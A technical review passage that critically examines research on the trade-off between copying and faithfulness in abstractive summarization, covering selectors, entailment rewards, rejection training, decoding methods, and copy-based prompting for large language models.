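A system can sometimes be evaluated without a full control curve. If copying less normally lowers faithfulness, a system that is both more abstractive and more faithful than its untreated baseline should also be above the curve. This assumes that the baseline is on the curve. On Gigaword, the baseline was 3.8 points below it, so a system could slightly beat the baseline on both measures and still be below the curve.

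### Choosing among four summaries

Ladhak and colleagues had human votes on the faithfulness of four summaries of each article, one from each control model. They used the votes to test how well a system could do if it always knew which summaries were faithful, and called such a system an oracle because a real summarizer would not have the votes. Their best oracle picks the most faithful of the four summaries and breaks ties by choosing the most abstractive.

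On Gigaword, this oracle scored 98.0% at a coverage of 63.55%, compared with 81.1% on the control curve at the same coverage. On WikiHow, it scored 98.6%, compared with about 83.6% on the curve, again at the same coverage. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that controlling how much a system copies should make it possible to reduce the trade-off.

The oracle's scores are weaker evidence than they look because, with four summaries per article, at least one is likely to be faithful. If the four Gigaword models made errors independently at their measured rates, 99.9% of articles would have at least one faithful summary.

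The oracle also chose each summary using the same three votes that determined its score, so lucky votes raised the score. Suppose all four summaries of an article were equally good, and each worker had an 82% chance, the controls' average, of accepting any one of them. Choosing the summary with the most votes would then give a score of 98.6%, even though it was no better than the others. Real votes contain some information about quality, but new votes on the chosen summaries would be needed to measure how much of the 98% comes from quality rather than luck.

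Ladhak and colleagues then built a selector that works without human votes on the article in question:

1. The four control models each summarize the article.
2. A version of FactCC, fine-tuned on the human judgments of the controls' summaries, gives each candidate a faithfulness score.
3. The selector discards candidates that score below a threshold.
4. It returns the most abstractive candidate that remains.

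They used tenfold cross-validation, each time training FactCC on nine tenths of the data and using it to score the remaining tenth. Unlike the oracle, the selector therefore has no access to the votes on the data being scored.

Selector-ROC sets the threshold to maximize the area under the ROC curve. For a single threshold, this means maximizing the average of two rates: the share of faithful summaries it accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Other versions maximize the F-score:

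F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of accepted summaries that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful summaries that are accepted. A smaller β gives precision more weight, which makes the selector stricter and its output more extractive. The last column of the table comes from interpolating along the control curve.

| Gigaword system | Coverage | Faithfulness | Distance from the curve |
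|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.12% | 83.33% | −3.8 |
| Selector-ROC | 64.58% | 84.17% | +2.5 |
| Selector, β = 0.4 | 59.79% | 81.67% | +2.7 |
| Selector, β = 0.2 | 68.38% | 86.00% | +2.2 |
| Selector, β = 0.1 | 79.92% | 88.00% | +0.1 |

A random mix of two neighboring controls would fall on the curve. Selector-ROC's 2.5 points above it are therefore the gain from using the classifier instead of choosing at random with the same coverage. On WikiHow, Selector-ROC was 1.2 points above the curve.

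Neither difference is clearly larger than sampling error. If the scores' errors were independent, the 2.5-point difference would have a standard error of 1.9 to 3.3. The true standard error is probably smaller, because the selector and the controls share many summaries and votes. Results at the other thresholds were also above the curve, but they came from the same candidates, so they add little independent confirmation.

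The comparison also favors the selector, which had four candidate summaries per article and several hundred human judgments to learn from, while each control had one candidate and no human judgments. A fairer control would generate four summaries and use the same classifier to choose among them.

Better selection still helps a reader who sees only the final summary. One WikiHow article tells people with diarrhea to drink water and, in severe cases, drinks that replace electrolytes. The baseline wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated", while the selector chose a version with "fluids", a word that covers both. But the gain comes from checking summaries more carefully, and none of the four models paraphrases any better than before.

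### Rewarding summaries that the article entails

Roit and colleagues changed the summarizer itself with their entailment-based reinforcement learning. Each word that the model generates earns a reward:

reward = (1 − α) × entailment + α × log(original probability ÷ current probability)

The entailment part is zero until the summary ends, when it becomes the logarithm of a classifier's estimate of the probability that the article entails the whole summary. The second part compares the probabilities that the original summarizer and the new model give each word. On average, it equals minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so it penalizes the new model for moving far from the original. Without this penalty, the new model could earn a high reward with short, uninformative sentences.

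Roit and colleagues trained one version with a penalty of α = 0.1 and another with a stronger penalty of α = 0.2. The last two columns of the table are estimates made by multiplying average length by average coverage.

| 11-billion-parameter T5 | Supported | Coverage | Length in tokens | Copied tokens | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.3% | 68.9% | 21.7 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
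| Reward, stronger penalty | 39.0% | 72.1% | 20.1 | 14.5 | 5.6 |
| Reward, weaker penalty | 56.6% | 75.0% | 17.7 | 13.3 | 4.4 |

Sampling error cannot explain the 29-point gain of the version with the weaker penalty. The published margins of error treat the three ratings of each summary as independent, but even if the raters had always agreed, making the effective sample only 100 summaries, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 13 points.

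Extra copying also probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Coverage rose by 6.1 points, which would add only 4.5 points of faithfulness even at the steepest slope on the Gigaword curve. The slope for XSum could be steeper, but it would have to be more than six times as steep to explain the whole gain. Coverage rose even though the summaries contain fewer copied tokens than before, because the model dropped only about a tenth of its copied tokens but a third of its new ones.

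Brevity probably accounts for more. If every token had the same independent chance of making a summary unfaithful, shortening the summaries from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens would raise the supported share from 27% to 35%. If only new tokens carried that risk, reducing them from 6.7 to 4.4 would raise it to 43%. These rough models leave 14 to 22 points unexplained. The rest could come from more accurate wording, or from the model learning which details were riskiest to include.

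The shorter summaries did not appear worse overall in the human ratings. The share rated salient rose from 61.6% to 78.0%, and the share rated concise from 35.0% to 61.0%. But a summary could easily do well on both measures by leaving out minor details. Roit and colleagues examined a sample of 60 changed summaries and found that such omissions were common and that 13 summaries replaced a specific claim with a broader one. For example, a summary about two astronauts replaced "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth".

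Results from two earlier methods show that systems can copy similar amounts but differ in faithfulness. CLIFF, which trains a model to distinguish reference summaries from corrupted versions of them, had a coverage of 73.4%, but raters found only 28.3% of its summaries supported. FactPegasus, which combines special pretraining with cleaned data, copied slightly more than the 220-million-parameter T5 trained with the entailment reward (78.3% coverage against 76.1%), but the entailment classifier accepted only 62.0% of its summaries, compared with 79.9% for T5. This comparison is biased toward T5 because the same classifier supplied its training reward, but FactPegasus also scored lower on a separate question-answering metric. Both earlier methods used different models and training from T5, so neither is an untreated control.

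Researchers also need to check summary length. In one experiment, the small T5's summaries shrank to half the length of the references as it learned to score well on the classifier. The larger models' summaries shrank much less.

This is strong evidence that training can improve faithfulness by more than extra copying would explain. To separate the effect of brevity from that of better paraphrasing, researchers would need to train T5 models on XSum references with different coverage and compare summaries that have 75% coverage and about 18 tokens.

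### Learning that a detail is missing

Roit and colleagues needed a separate classifier to identify unsupported summaries. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* instead lets the summarizer learn which reference words it cannot predict from the source. During training, the model can assign some of its probability to a "reject" option.

If r is the probability of rejection and q is the probability of the reference word among the ordinary words, the loss is:

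loss = −(1 − r) × log q − α × log(1 − r)

When r is zero, this is the ordinary loss. Suppose a reference includes a grant amount that the article never mentions, and q for that amount is 1%. The ordinary loss is 4.6. With α = 1, a rejection probability of 78% lowers it to 2.5. For a word with a q of 50%, the same rejection probability would raise the loss from 0.7 to 1.7. In this simple case, rejection lowers the loss only when q is below e^(−α), which is 37% for α = 1 and 14% for α = 2.

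The researchers apply this loss only to names, numbers and similar details, after an initial period of ordinary training. When the finished model writes a summary, it never outputs the reject option. Beam search instead subtracts a penalty from each candidate:

score = log P(summary) − λ × average of log(1 ÷ (1 − r))

A larger λ makes the search avoid summaries with words to which the model assigns a high probability of rejection. The table shows results for BART on 3,000 XSum articles. DAE and FactCC are the percentages of summaries that each metric classifies as faithful.

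| Version | New words | DAE | FactCC | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 27.9% | 34.6% | 22.8% | 45.1 |
| Loss Truncation, 70% dropped | 26.6% | 38.8% | 25.5% | 42.7 |
| Rejection training, λ = 0 | 28.1% | 39.1% | 26.1% | 45.1 |
| Rejection training, λ = 2 | 28.1% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 43.4 |
| Rejection training, λ = 5 | 29.0% | 43.4% | 32.3% | 41.4 |

The researchers report a positive relation between faithfulness and abstractiveness, based on a plot of DAE against coverage. The points for their own method come from different values of λ, and those for Loss Truncation come from dropping different shares of the training data. Every point has had some treatment for faithfulness, so neither line is a control curve. The positive slope also covers a very small range, since the share of new words rose by only 1.1 percentage points between ordinary BART and the strongest setting.

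A more cautious reading is that DAE scores rose by almost 9 points without any increase in copying. With 3,000 articles, the rise in DAE is far larger than sampling error, and larger than the gap between the Gigaword baseline and its controls, although that gap was measured in human ratings rather than DAE scores.

The researchers also asked annotators to compare summaries of 150 articles. The annotators preferred the version with λ = 2 to ordinary BART in 39.3% of cases and preferred BART in 23.3%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. They also preferred it to a form of Loss Truncation that drops single words, by 32.0% to 26.0%, but this difference could be due to chance. The λ = 2 version used more new words than that system (28.1% against 25.3%), so rejection made the summaries more abstractive with no sign of a loss in faithfulness. The researchers had excluded pairs of summaries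 that shared more than 70% of their words, so these preferences may overstate the average difference.

In a test on 835 labeled names, numbers and other details, the model rejected 77.6% of the false additions but only 25.4% of the true additions that were missing from the source. The method therefore misses many hallucinations under the strict definition of faithfulness, which counts these true additions as hallucinations. The model also rejected 13.0% of the details that the source supported.

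The summaries may have become vaguer, though they did not get shorter. One article about a new cancer research center mentions funding but gives no amount. All six of BART's candidate summaries included a made-up amount, ranging from £1.2 million to £5 million. The new method's summary says only that details of the center "have been revealed", which avoids the error but leaves out the funding. Annotators who judge only faithfulness would not penalize this omission.

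Another published example contains an error that the method was not designed to prevent, one about what happened rather than about a name or number. A judge released a woman on bail on condition that she stay in a hospital. BART's summary invented a "two-year-old daughter" as the victim. The new summary removes the daughter, but says the woman "has been remanded in custody" after being granted bail.

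### Checking how a summary would end

The lookahead method in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* leaves the model unchanged and scores each possible next word during the search:

score = log P(words so far) + w × faithfulness of the completed summary

The faithfulness term is BERTScore precision against the source, and w sets its weight. If the most probable next word would lead to an unfaithful sentence, the program can choose a less probable word.

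On 200 XSum articles, workers found no factual error in 56.5% of the summaries generated with lookahead, compared with 43.5% for ordinary beam search. The 13-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points. A simpler method, which generates ten summaries and picks the one with the best combined metric score, reached 49.5%.

The experiment had no controls, but the BART results of Dreyer and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the 7.3% drop in MINT contributed to the 13-point gain in faithfulness. They measured a MINT of about 81% for BART on XSum, so the drop would be about 6 points. At the slopes calculated from their ratings, that corresponds to between 2 and 5 points of faithfulness. The remaining 8 to 11 points are roughly twice the standard error. The two studies used different raters and instructions, though their figures for ordinary BART are close (43.5% and 45.3%).

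The lookahead summaries do not seem to have become less informative. Workers who compared five methods chose the lookahead summary as the most informative more often than as the least informative, by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for beam search. Lookahead is therefore one of the better-supported cases, though it still needs a control curve with ratings from the same workers.

The researchers also added MINT, with a weight of 25%, to the quantity that lookahead maximizes. This recovered some abstractiveness but slightly reduced faithfulness.

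Lookahead takes 3 seconds per summary when it completes each candidate greedily, compared with 0.39 seconds for plain greedy decoding. To save time, the researchers trained a new model to imitate the more faithful summaries, then repeated the process with the new model as the teacher. In an experiment with the simpler ranking method, the error rate measured by DAE fell from 65.4% for plain greedy decoding to 58.8% after the first round of this training and 45.9% after the fifth. These results do not include a measure of copying, which a later study suggests is needed.

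### Newer training methods

In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) trained language models to prefer the summaries they generated with beam search over those they generated with random sampling. After one round of training, GPT-J's AlignScore on Reddit posts rose from 89.2 to 91.6.

When Choi and colleagues repeated the training over three rounds, AlignScore and coverage rose while MINT fell. In their example, the third-round summary was close to the title of the post. They attribute this to beam search, whose summaries already copy somewhat more, and list it as a limitation. Since AlignScore can also drop when a summary merely paraphrases its source, these results are consistent with a model that only moved toward the extractive end of the trade-off curve.

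In the study's human evaluation, people compared the new method with a model trained on human preferences and chose the new method in 51 of 100 cases. But the researchers had selected 50 cases in which AlignScore accepted only the new method's summary and 50 in which it accepted only the other model's, so the result is weak evidence of which system is more faithful in general.

In other studies, human ratings improved a great deal but there was no measure of copying. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, generate several summaries of each article and rank them with DAE or BARTScore. They then train the model to give higher-ranked summaries a higher probability. For comparison, they trained another model in the same way with ROUGE. An expert judged the results:

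| Metric used in training | CNN/DailyMail, faithful | XSum, faithful |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 76% | 38% |
| BARTScore | 99% | 51% |
| DAE | 99% | 50% |

The gains are larger than sampling error, but Chern and colleagues report neither copying nor length. DAE scores correlate closely with density, so training a model to satisfy DAE strongly rewards copying. On CNN/DailyMail, where copying whole sentences usually introduces no errors, copying alone could produce a score near 99%. The ROUGE-trained model is also a questionable control. In the lookahead study, workers found no errors in 98% of the summaries from ordinary BART with beam search, so training with ROUGE may have made the comparison model less faithful than one without that training. The XSum result is harder to achieve by copying, but a coverage figure is still needed to assess it.

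*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* uses more precise feedback. The researchers had four language models write summaries, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported words. They then trained models to imitate the summaries without errors and to avoid the marked words. They compared three ways of doing the second part:

- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training signal for the marked words.
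- Unlikelihood training minimizes −log(1 − P) for each marked word, where P is the probability the model gives it.
- Task vector negation trains a separate model on the unfaithful summaries, then subtracts part of what that model learned from the weights of the main one.

The baseline learned only from the summaries without errors, so the comparison measures the effect of the marked words. For Llama-3.1-8B on XSum, task vector negation raised AlignScore from 0.906 to 0.935. On dialogues, it raised the GPT-4o consistency score from 4.58 to 4.76 out of 5, but BARTScore got slightly worse.

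The main results include no human ratings and no measure of copying or length. AlignScore fell by 0.14 when Mujahid and colleagues paraphrased legal summaries without changing their meaning, so a small increase in copying might explain a rise of 0.03. The GPT-4o score is less likely to depend on copying, but GPT-4o was also used to select the words that the models learned to avoid. The models may therefore have learned GPT-4o's standards and its mistakes.

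A published example shows that errors remain. In a dialogue, Pam has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday party, so Robert agrees to pick up the balloons. The summary from task vector negation says Pam asked Robert to help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning. The summary from the unlikelihood method correctly says she asked him to pick up balloons.

Some papers from 2026 measure copying but don't show an improvement in faithfulness at the same level of copying. *BLooP* acknowledges that its method, which makes a language model favor word pairs from the source, increases faithfulness at the expense of abstraction. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama's summaries contained 4.0% of the references' new words without the method and 2.0% with it. The share of Llama's own new words that matched the references hardly changed (4.8% and 4.9%). These figures suggest that the model wrote about half as many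 new words with the method. The paper describes the copying as selective because the share of matching new words rose, but for single words the increase is negligible. The rise for word pairs, from 3.2% to 3.6%, is slightly better evidence.

*SCURank* (2026) reports that a small model copies less when trained on summaries from nine different language models than when trained on the basic training set. Its analysis of writing style gives coverage and density but no matching faithfulness score, so it doesn't show whether the new wording is accurate.

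*SinBrief* (2026), which presents a system for summarizing Sinhala legal documents, reports both copying and an automatic faithfulness score. The paper claims that the system generates more novel text than any of the baselines. This is true by density, which is about 3 for SinBrief and 4 for the two neural baselines, but by coverage SinBrief copies more, at about 96% compared with 86% to 91%. The paper treats its SummaC scores only as relative indicators because the system's shorter sentences are easier for that metric to verify. A comparison at equal length would show whether its summaries are more accurate or only easier to check.

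## Whether the trade-off holds for large language models

Ladhak et al. and Dreyer et al. plotted their trade-off curves using models fine-tuned on reference summaries, many of which contain details missing from the source. A prompted language model is given only an instruction and the source, so it has no such references to imitate unless its developer used a summarization dataset in earlier training. The absence of these references removes one cause of hallucination but leaves others, such as mistakes in merging sentences. One would therefore expect the trade-off to be weaker in these models, but not to disappear.

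Language models also learn many facts in training that they can add to a summary. *BLooP* cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 added more unsupported information to news summaries than to legal or biomedical ones, even though news is far more common in their training data. This may be because the models have learned more about the people and events in the news, and so have more to add.

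### Early evidence from news summaries

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found that people strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned models, even though GPT-3 was given only a task description. Its summaries also avoided the poor faithfulness that models learn from particular datasets. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared ten models and found that training to follow instructions mattered more than model size. Raters judged the best model's summaries about as good as those of freelance writers, though the writers paraphrased more.

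Neither result shows that the trade-off has disappeared, since a model can be faithful and popular while still copying heavily. The trade-off persisted for open-source language models in the human scores of *UniSumEval*, and Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering.

### Wording and faithfulness in newer models

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, measured both quantities in summaries from more recent models. GPT-4.1 summarized 100 documents from each of eight datasets, first with a plain prompt and then with eight strategies that add steps to the task. These fall into three groups:

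- Augmentation gives the model extra material, such as sentences it has extracted from the document or questions it has answered about it.
- Organization has the model write a plan first, or summarize the document in pieces and combine the results.
- Reflection has the model criticize and revise a draft, or choose the best of several.

Three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5), which work through a problem internally before they answer, received only the plain prompt.

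The table averages Yuan and Zhang's published scores for prompts that included two examples. The plain prompt and reflection gave the least abstractive summaries, and organization gave the most. The reasoning models were relatively extractive. Yuan and Zhang conclude from the SummaC scores that more abstractive summaries are less faithful, but their AlignScore results do not fit that conclusion.

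| Group | Abstractiveness | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Low | 35.3 | 57.6 |
| Reflection | Low | 31.3 | 58.9 |
| Augmentation | Middle | 32.5 | 60.7 |
| Organization | High | 30.1 | 61.3 |
| Reasoning models | Relatively low | 33.9 | 66.3 |

Among the four GPT-4.1 groups, the most abstractive has the lowest SummaC score and the highest AlignScore, so only the SummaC results suggest a trade-off. A bias toward copied text probably does not explain the AlignScore results, because it would raise the scores of the less abstractive groups.

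The scores for prompts without examples are harder to trust. On WikiHow, four of the twelve systems have AlignScores between 77 and 94, and the other eight score between 38 and 47. On Multi-News, the same four score between 34 and 52, and the other eight score between 87 and 90. Real differences in faithfulness are unlikely to reverse this neatly, so the researchers may have scored the two groups differently. The scores for chain-of-thought prompting are also identical with and without examples. Yuan and Zhang's main correlation, −0.685 between AlignScore and similarity to the reference summary, comes from the scores for prompts without examples.

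Two PhD students also rated five of the systems from 1 to 5, which is better evidence. GPT-5 scored highest for faithfulness, at 4.42. The strategy in which GPT-4.1 extracts important sentences before writing scored lowest, at 3.98, so extracting sentences first did not make the final summary more faithful. Brevity does not explain GPT-5's lead, because its summaries were the least concise of the five and scored 4.48 for completeness, compared with 2.77 for the extraction strategy. G-Eval, an automatic judge, gave all five systems between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, so its scores showed almost none of the difference the students found.

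GPT-5's lead cannot settle the question, because GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4.1 and also copies relatively heavily. A suitable control would be to compare GPT-5's own summaries when it is prompted to copy more or less.

One published example contains an error that has little to do with unusual wording. According to a WikiHow article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks, two to three inches is best for cooking, but sticks to be eaten raw can be longer. The strategy that summarizes text in parts lost this distinction when it combined the parts, and gave two to three inches as the length for all sticks.

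Yuan and Zhang also varied how much reasoning the models did. With GPT-5, more reasoning lowered both faithfulness metrics on three datasets. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed. On scientific papers, raising its reasoning budget from 0 to 1,024 lowered AlignScore from 0.88 to 0.75 but raised SummaC from 0.48 to 0.53. The reported results of both experiments omit how much the summaries copied from the source at each setting, so a lower score could mean more errors or only more rewording.

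### Public rankings of hallucination

Rankings cover many more models than a single study can, but they are not designed to measure the trade-off. Vectara, a company that builds search and question-answering software, publishes one of the best known. It has models summarize a fixed set of documents and scores the results with its own classifier. The ranking lists each model's hallucination rate, how often it answered and the average length of its summaries, but not how much it copied from the documents.

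Vectara acknowledges in its documentation that a program that only copied from the source would have no hallucinations, and says that its ranking measures factual consistency, not the quality of the summaries. That is a reasonable limit for a ranking, but it means that a model could rise by copying more. Publishing coverage and density next to the hallucination rate would show when this had happened and would need no extra human work.

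### BLooP: favoring word pairs from the source

Some developers make language models copy more on purpose. *BLooP* does this while the model writes, without any training. The program first lists every pair of adjacent tokens (words or pieces of words) within a sentence of the source. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. If the previous token and a candidate form a pair on the list, the program adds a constant, α:

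new score = old score + α

The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Adding α to a candidate's score therefore multiplies its weight by e^α before rescaling. The researchers chose α = 3 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4 for Mistral Nemo and 6 for Gemma 2 9B, which multiply the weight by about 20, 55 and 400.

In the supreme court example, suppose the model gives "decision" a probability of 60% and "verdict" 5% after "the supreme court reserved its". The source contains "its verdict", so α = 3 raises the weight of "verdict" from 5 to about 100, above the 60 for "decision". With α = 6, a starting probability of only 0.15% would be enough for "verdict" to overtake "decision". Dreyer and colleagues' reward for copying is gentler at first because it grows with the length of the copied run. At h = 2, it reaches a factor of about 20 only at the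 ninth consecutive copied word.

The program does not change the scores when the model's highest-scoring token would end the summary, so the bonus does not prolong it. It adds the same bonus to every token that continues a source pair, which preserves the ranking among those tokens.

On CNN/DailyMail, BLooP changed which token ranked first at 10% of steps for Llama and 14% for Gemma. The paper also reports how often the last generated token appears in the source followed by another token, a measure similar to coverage.

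| Model on CNN/DailyMail | Without BLooP | With BLooP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 91.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 90.5% |

Human raters compared summaries that Llama generated with and without BLooP for 50 articles. They judged the BLooP version more faithful in 9 cases and less faithful in 4, with 37 ties. The paper describes this as a significant improvement, but if the two versions were equally faithful, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would still occur about 27% of the time. The raters were almost evenly divided on informativeness (24 to 26) and called all 50 pairs a tie for readability. Llama's copying also changed the least of any model's, so the ratings are limited evidence about the stronger effect on Gemma.

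The automatic results are more extensive, but most of them don't measure faithfulness. ROUGE and BARTScore rose for most combinations of model and news dataset. The paper uses both to compare a summary with the human reference, so neither score shows whether the source supports the new text.

The paper also does not compare BLooP with an equally extractive control, so even a clear gain in faithfulness could come entirely from extra copying. One suitable control would be the same model instructed to stay close to the article's wording, with the instruction adjusted until the model copied as much as it does with BLooP.

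BLooP may also introduce some new errors. It uses only one previous token, so a summary can move from one source sentence to another at any word they share. If a source contains "the court fined the company" and "the minister praised the court", BLooP would reward every pair of words in the false claim "the minister praised the company", because each pair occurs in the source.

One of the paper's examples contains such an error. The article says that the chairman of Sheffield Wednesday, a football club, described three men as forming "a three-man sporting director by committee". It separately quotes the departing chief executive, Paul Aldridge. With BLooP, Gemma's summary says that "Aldridge said the trio would form" the committee. Both "Aldridge said" and "said the" occur in the article, but the chairman made the statement. Without BLooP, Gemma's summary wrongly lists Aldridge as one of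 the three. The researchers chose this article because BLooP had improved the summaries from all three models on every metric.

### Copy-Paste: training a model to rely on the text it is given

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, go further by treating copying as the goal. Their task is to answer a question from a supplied passage, so the results may not apply to summarization, which also requires selecting and condensing information.

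One analysis used existing answers from six language models to 839 questions, in which people had marked the hallucinated words. Models with higher coverage and density had fewer such words. But this compares different models, and a more capable model might hallucinate less for other reasons.

Long and colleagues then wrote three prompts that increase copying:

- CP-Order has the model select relevant sentences from the passage and put them in a sensible order.
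- CP-Link also lets it write short transitions between them.
- CP-Refine has one copy of the model write an answer and another criticize it for too little copying, poor support, irrelevance or awkward wording. The first then revises until the answer reaches a set score.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3 on the same 839 questions. The scores in the last column come from a language model that judged pairs of answers for two kinds of hallucination. They work like chess ratings, so a higher score means the judge found fewer or less serious hallucinations.

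| Prompt | MiniCheck | AlignScore | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4 | 59.6 | 1433 |
| With citations | 62.3 | 64.5 | 1538 |
| CP-Order | 75.5 | 92.9 | 1567 |
| CP-Link | 70.6 | 72.5 | 1372 |
| CP-Refine | 77.1 | 90.0 | 1590 |

CP-Refine and CP-Order do best on all three measures. But a model that follows the CP-Order prompt answers only with sentences from the passage, so almost all of them should be supported. The AlignScore result is close to that, while the MiniCheck score is only 75.5. This gap between the metrics, on text that should be copied, is nearly as large as some of the gains.

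The judge rated CP-Link lowest, below even the ordinary prompt. With Llama 3.1, CP-Link also had the lowest average rating across three datasets. Its answers differ from CP-Order's mainly in the transitions, which are not supposed to add facts. But a word such as "therefore" can create a false connection between two accurate sentences, as "That's why" did in the Everest summary. On this evidence, adding a few linking words to copied sentences can do more harm than rewriting the whole answer.

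In the second stage, Long and colleagues trained smaller models to prefer the copied answers. For each of 365 questions, the program generated six answers, three with the new prompts and three with ordinary ones. It filtered them for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, and a language model ranked those that passed. Where the correct answer was known, the program added it to the best copied response and added wrong answers to the other copied ones. The smaller models then trained on about five pairs of better and worse responses per question, using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

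The main test, FaithEval, consists of multiple-choice questions about science passages that contain deliberately false information. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches the passage. GPT-4o's reported accuracy is 47.5%, probably because it often gives the true answer instead. ConFiQA is a similar test built from altered facts. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training method | Questions used in training | FaithEval | ConFiQA |
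|---|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5% | 74.4% |
| Copy-Paste | 365 | 92.8% | 83.6% |

Long and colleagues emphasize Copy-Paste's gain on FaithEval, which was 12.2 to 24.5 points over the best alternative for the three models they trained. However, 241 of their 365 training questions came from FaithEval, and they tested on the other 759, so the models had trained on the same kind of question. Context-DPO, which was trained on ConFiQA, scored higher than Copy-Paste on that benchmark. Copy-Paste scored 9 points higher on ConFiQA than ParamMute, which was trained on neither benchmark, and did so with only 365 training questions. The 24.5-point gain was on Llama 3.1, where the alternatives did not include any of the other trained models.

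An equally extractive control would not help much here, because the score measures whether the model relies on the passage, and a multiple-choice answer leaves nothing to copy. A more useful control would be trained the same way, including on the added correct answers, but with accurate paraphrases as the preferred responses. If it did just as well, the benefit would come from learning to rely on the passage rather than from copying it.

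When Long and colleagues analyzed the trained models, they found that the internal representations of information from the passage had hardly changed, but those of remembered information had. They infer that the training reduced the models' confidence in remembered information. This could reduce additions from outside the source, whether true or false, but it would not prevent a model from misusing what the source contains.

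They also argue that copying limits the model to words in the passage, which lowers entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, and so reduces hallucination. But this limit does not always lower entropy. If a model gives one word outside the passage a probability of 90% and ten passage words 1% each, the entropy is 0.56. If training divides all the probability equally among the ten passage words, the entropy rises to 2.30.

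### What readers gain and lose from rewording

Both methods give up new wording to stay faithful. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the new wording affects the reader. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* tests this with answers to 480 questions from four sources: ordinary web searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining several facts, and medical questions.

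The study defines five kinds of answer by what the writer may do with the sources. It also includes two systems that represent practice at the time. One had GPT-4 answer from memory and then searched for citations with Google's Vertex tool. The other was Google's Gemini as it worked in August and September 2024. The last column shows how many citations failed a manual check because the quoted source supported nothing in the sentence that cited it.

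| Answer | What the writer may do | Average words | Failed citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | List passages from the sources | 236 | not given |
| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few words | 57 | 3 of 1,383 |
| Paraphrased | Reword, but keep all the information | 60 | not given |
| Entailed | Also leave things out and draw conclusions | 33 | 23 of 998 |
| Abstractive | Also add claims without a source | 38 | not given |
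| GPT-4 with Vertex | Answer first, find citations later | 34 | 34 of 193 |
| Gemini | Varies | 48 | 28 of 244 |

This is one of the better-controlled comparisons of wording in language models because GPT-4 produced the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers by rewriting the quoted ones, so the same model worked from the same evidence each time. The failure rate rose from 0.2% for quoted answers to 2.3% for entailed ones, so a small trade-off remains. Writing from memory caused far more failures than rewording did, with a rate of 18% for GPT-4 with Vertex, which wrote its answers before it had any sources.

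This measure is lenient because a citation passes if it supports any part of the sentence. Raters also checked whether the citations supported everything in each sentence. The share of fully supported sentences declined as answers became more abstractive. It dropped sharply for the answers classed as abstractive, which are allowed to add unsourced claims, to 43% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 15% for Gemini.

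All three quoted answers that failed took their quotations out of context. One repeated a statement about property rights in India word for word, but the source includes that statement only in an exam question that asks whether it is true or false.

The raters judged whether each answer addressed the question, was concise and had a suitable style, and they found the more abstractive answers more useful. The study reports that perceived usefulness rose by over 200% from the extractive answers to those from GPT-4 with Vertex. That figure must use a rescaled score, since even a rise from the lowest to the highest point of the study's three-point scale is exactly 200%. The raters did not check whether the answers were correct, so they could have rated a wrong answer as useful.

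Paraphrased sentences also took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, and sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took up to three times as long. A reader checking a quotation only needs to find it and make sure the context has not changed its meaning, while a reader checking a paraphrase also has to decide whether the new words mean the same thing. These times are per sentence, so a short entailed answer may take less extra time overall.

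The case for abstraction as a goal in itself is strongest when the sources do not answer the question in a usable form. In one example, the user wants to know whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four facts about the films and their directors, from which the reader must work out the answer, while the entailed answer begins with "No". In another, a quotation about "a bicameral General Convention" is accurate but useless to a third-grader. When a quoted answer had less than the top rating for usefulness, the entailed version received the top rating 90% of the time, compared with 65% for the paraphrased version.

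The case for copying is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences and the sources are already well written. The study recommends extracts or quotations for lawyers looking for relevant documents and for doctors reading patient histories. In its survey of 200 people, those who had used both search engines and language models preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, mainly because they could see where the information came from. Long and colleagues similarly argue that, for medical questions, copied text serves as its own evidence, so an answer needs no separate system of citations. They add in their ethics statement that a model that copies will also repeat any errors or bias in the source.

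Some tasks need both faithfulness and abstractiveness. An exact copy of a medical record doesn't help a patient who cannot understand it, but a mistake in a simpler version could be dangerous. For such tasks, the study recommends paraphrased or entailed answers that an expert then checks.

For the medical questions and those that combine several facts, paraphrased answers were no more useful than quoted ones and took longer to check. Answers became more useful only when the model could also leave out details and draw conclusions. Paraphrased answers would score much higher than quoted ones on novel n-grams and MINT, so a developer who trained a model to score well on these measures could make its answers harder to check without making them more useful.
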